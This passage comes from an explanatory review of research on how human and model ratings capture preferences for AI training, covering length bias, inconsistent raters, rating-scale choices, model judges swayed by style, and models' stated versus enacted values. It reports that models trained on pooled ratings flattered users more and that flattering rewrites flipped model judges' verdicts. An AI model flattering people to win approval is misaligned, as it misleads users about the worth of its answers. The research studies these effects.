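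The stated priorities differ little from each other, as is typical of direct ratings. Dividing each average score by the total gives weights from 0.10, for reflecting the participant's own values, to 0.16, for helpfulness. The questions also didn't say how widely the responses ranged on each quality, so someone who called safety important might have been thinking of dangers that none of the responses posed.

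Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each text to find the implied weights. Seven were meant to match the qualities in the survey, and the survey hadn't mentioned the other five. They compared only responses to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each one. The table shows how much a rating on the 1-to-100 scale changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Change in rating | In the survey? |
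|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 | Yes, as helpfulness |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes |
| Words of caution | +0.05 | Yes, as safety |

The largest weight belongs to length, a feature that nobody had asked about. Like any other weight, it depends on the range, in this case the range of lengths compared. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and the median response had 57, so the result doesn't imply that people want long responses.

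Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more, and found that the answer depended on how they measured the quality. The numbers below are the extra rating points a response received for being one standard deviation better on a quality when the person's relative priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure of the quality | Extra rating points |
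|---|---|
| One text feature | 0.00 |
| A mix of all twelve features, fitted to people's perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

The zero in the first row reflects the choice of text features more than people's priorities. For example, the researchers measured how factual a response was by counting numbers and capitalized words, which had almost no connection with how factual participants thought it was. Length was more clearly connected with participants' judgments. Someone who wants facts may therefore favor long responses because they seem more informative, so both the stated priority and the weight on length could be genuine.

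The match with other people's perceptions seems to depend on the specific quality a person valued. People who valued creativity, for instance, tended to favor models that others found creative, and not just good models in general. The models' scores on the seven qualities were highly correlated, but when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average effect fell from 0.93 (in an analysis of this measure alone) to −0.06. The effect is modest next to the 5.56 points for length, and it may be larger than the others partly because averaging many people's perceptions removes noise.

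People's specific requests about length were more informative about the weight they gave it than their relative priorities for the seven qualities, which added no detectable information. In optional comments after each conversation, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. Going from asking for brevity in none of their other conversations to asking in all of them would lower the weight on length by an estimated 6.16 points, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. Few people asked nearly that often, and the software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests.

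This is a reason for anyone using feedback as evidence of values to ask about concrete features that a model can vary, as well as broad qualities. "Do you want shorter answers?" is closer to asking about an improvement than "How important is helpfulness?"

### Predicting one person's choices

People differed in how much they rewarded length. The weight averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to identify these people reliably. Two estimates of each person's weights, each made from a random half of their conversations, had an average correlation of just 0.02. Simulations showed that histories this short would produce a correlation this low even if the differences between people were real.

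Personal information therefore did little to improve predictions. A model that treated everyone alike predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher in 65.8% of pairs. Adding a person's requests about response features such as length raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. No other personal information did better, and stated priorities gave no detectable improvement. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

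Kirk and colleagues found something similar when they brought PRISM participants back two years later. They had trained one language model on everybody's earlier ratings and another that also adapted to each participant. People chose the original model's first response in 22.0% of trials, the shared model's in 28.5% and the adapted model's in 31.8%, so most of the benefit came from training on the pooled ratings.

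That training also strengthened qualities people had rewarded but not asked for. The two trained models wrote longer responses than the others, flattered people more and did more to form a relationship with them. Participants rated flattering responses higher even after the researchers adjusted for length. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects, which a rating given minutes after a conversation can't measure. A person can enjoy flattery and still not want an assistant that flatters, so a high rating doesn't show that they would endorse giving flattery that much weight.

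### Ratings without a preference

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same response to the same message more than once. One participant gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion about the response and 14 to people forming one on the spot. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers chose only inconsistent cases. Among all the very similar pairs rated by the same person, about 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more.

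Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are consistent before training on them, but filtering for consistency can change whose views count. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters had rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter could therefore remove lenient views along with the noise.

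Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreement between people to causes such as vague requests and different tastes in style, so it is not just noise. Even when people are split, a standard reward model learns to strongly prefer one response.

### Rating scales and whose feedback counts

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how both the raters and the treatment of their answers affect a trained model. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses about gender on five qualities. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (The percentages come from an ordinal regression, where they normally describe odds and not average scores.)

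The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the toxicity ratings and had another model score their responses. A more negative score means a larger drop in toxicity from before training.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
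| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote on each response | −0.158 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. Switching from a two-point rating scale to a five-point one made a difference of 0.044, and keeping all the ratings instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084. Decisions that look purely technical can therefore affect a model more than the choice between two groups of raters.

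The results show the downside of discarding information people had already given. They don't show how people would answer on a shorter scale, because the researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point one. The researchers also left neutral answers out of the two-point version.

Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve disagreement. But averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though it reduces each response's ratings to one number. The benefit may come mainly from keeping the strength of people's judgments, which a majority vote discards. Requiring full agreement did worst, but it also left far less data, because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses. The experiment didn't measure whether a larger drop in toxicity meant a closer match to the raters' values.

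### When models act as judges

Developers often replace human raters with language models because they are cheaper, but the form of the question affects the models' judgments too. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four models judge pairs of responses, both by comparing the two and by scoring each separately from 1 to 7. They then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing its content. This reversed the verdict in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of cases with separate scores.

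In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions, so neither was better by the stated standard. Scoring each response separately produced ties in 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparing the two directly produced ties in only 2% to 7%, even though the judges could declare a tie. Seeing the responses side by side apparently led the judges to choose based on style instead.

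Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring each response separately for tasks such as checking whether it follows instructions. This works well when the standard is clear, but scores can be too coarse to show finer differences. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), model judges gave most responses high scores, which produced frequent ties and hid differences in quality. Irrelevant features are unlikely to change the scores of a judge that rates almost everything the same, but those scores also give little information about which responses are better.

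*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that human annotators judging aesthetic quality agreed with each other more in comparisons than in ratings, partly because they used the rating scale so differently. One annotator gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Higher agreement doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate, because annotators may be swayed by the same irrelevant features.

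A model's judgments are also a poor substitute for a particular person's. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants' profiles and conversations and asked it to rank the four versions as each participant would. It identified the participant's favorite in 40% of trials, compared with 69% for the participants' own ratings. It reproduced the overall ranking fairly well, except that it swapped the top two. Newer models may do better, but matching a group's average ranking would not show that a model can identify what an individual values.

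### The values that language models state

Researchers also ask language models about their own values, and the answers depend on which options the researchers offer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflicted. They ranked each model's values in both settings and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

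When models had to pick a side every time, their answers to abstract questions often matched their choices in dilemmas poorly. For one of Meta's large Llama models, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could give these answers in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

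The model was the same throughout, so the changes come from the questions and the analysis. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. For the abstract questions, this removed comparisons in which the model had no firm preference, and the remaining comparisons predicted its choices better. In the dilemmas, many models were neutral so often that too few decisions remained for a meaningful ranking. In that case, a correlation near zero shows a lack of usable answers, not that the model acts against its stated values.

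Forced choices can therefore make a model's values look more definite than they are, as they can for a person whose preferences have gaps. Reporting how often a model declines to choose, alongside the ranking, would show this. Even a ranking from a model's firmer answers had limited practical use. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as instructions, this rarely brought the model's choices in the dilemmas closer to that ranking, and often moved them further away.
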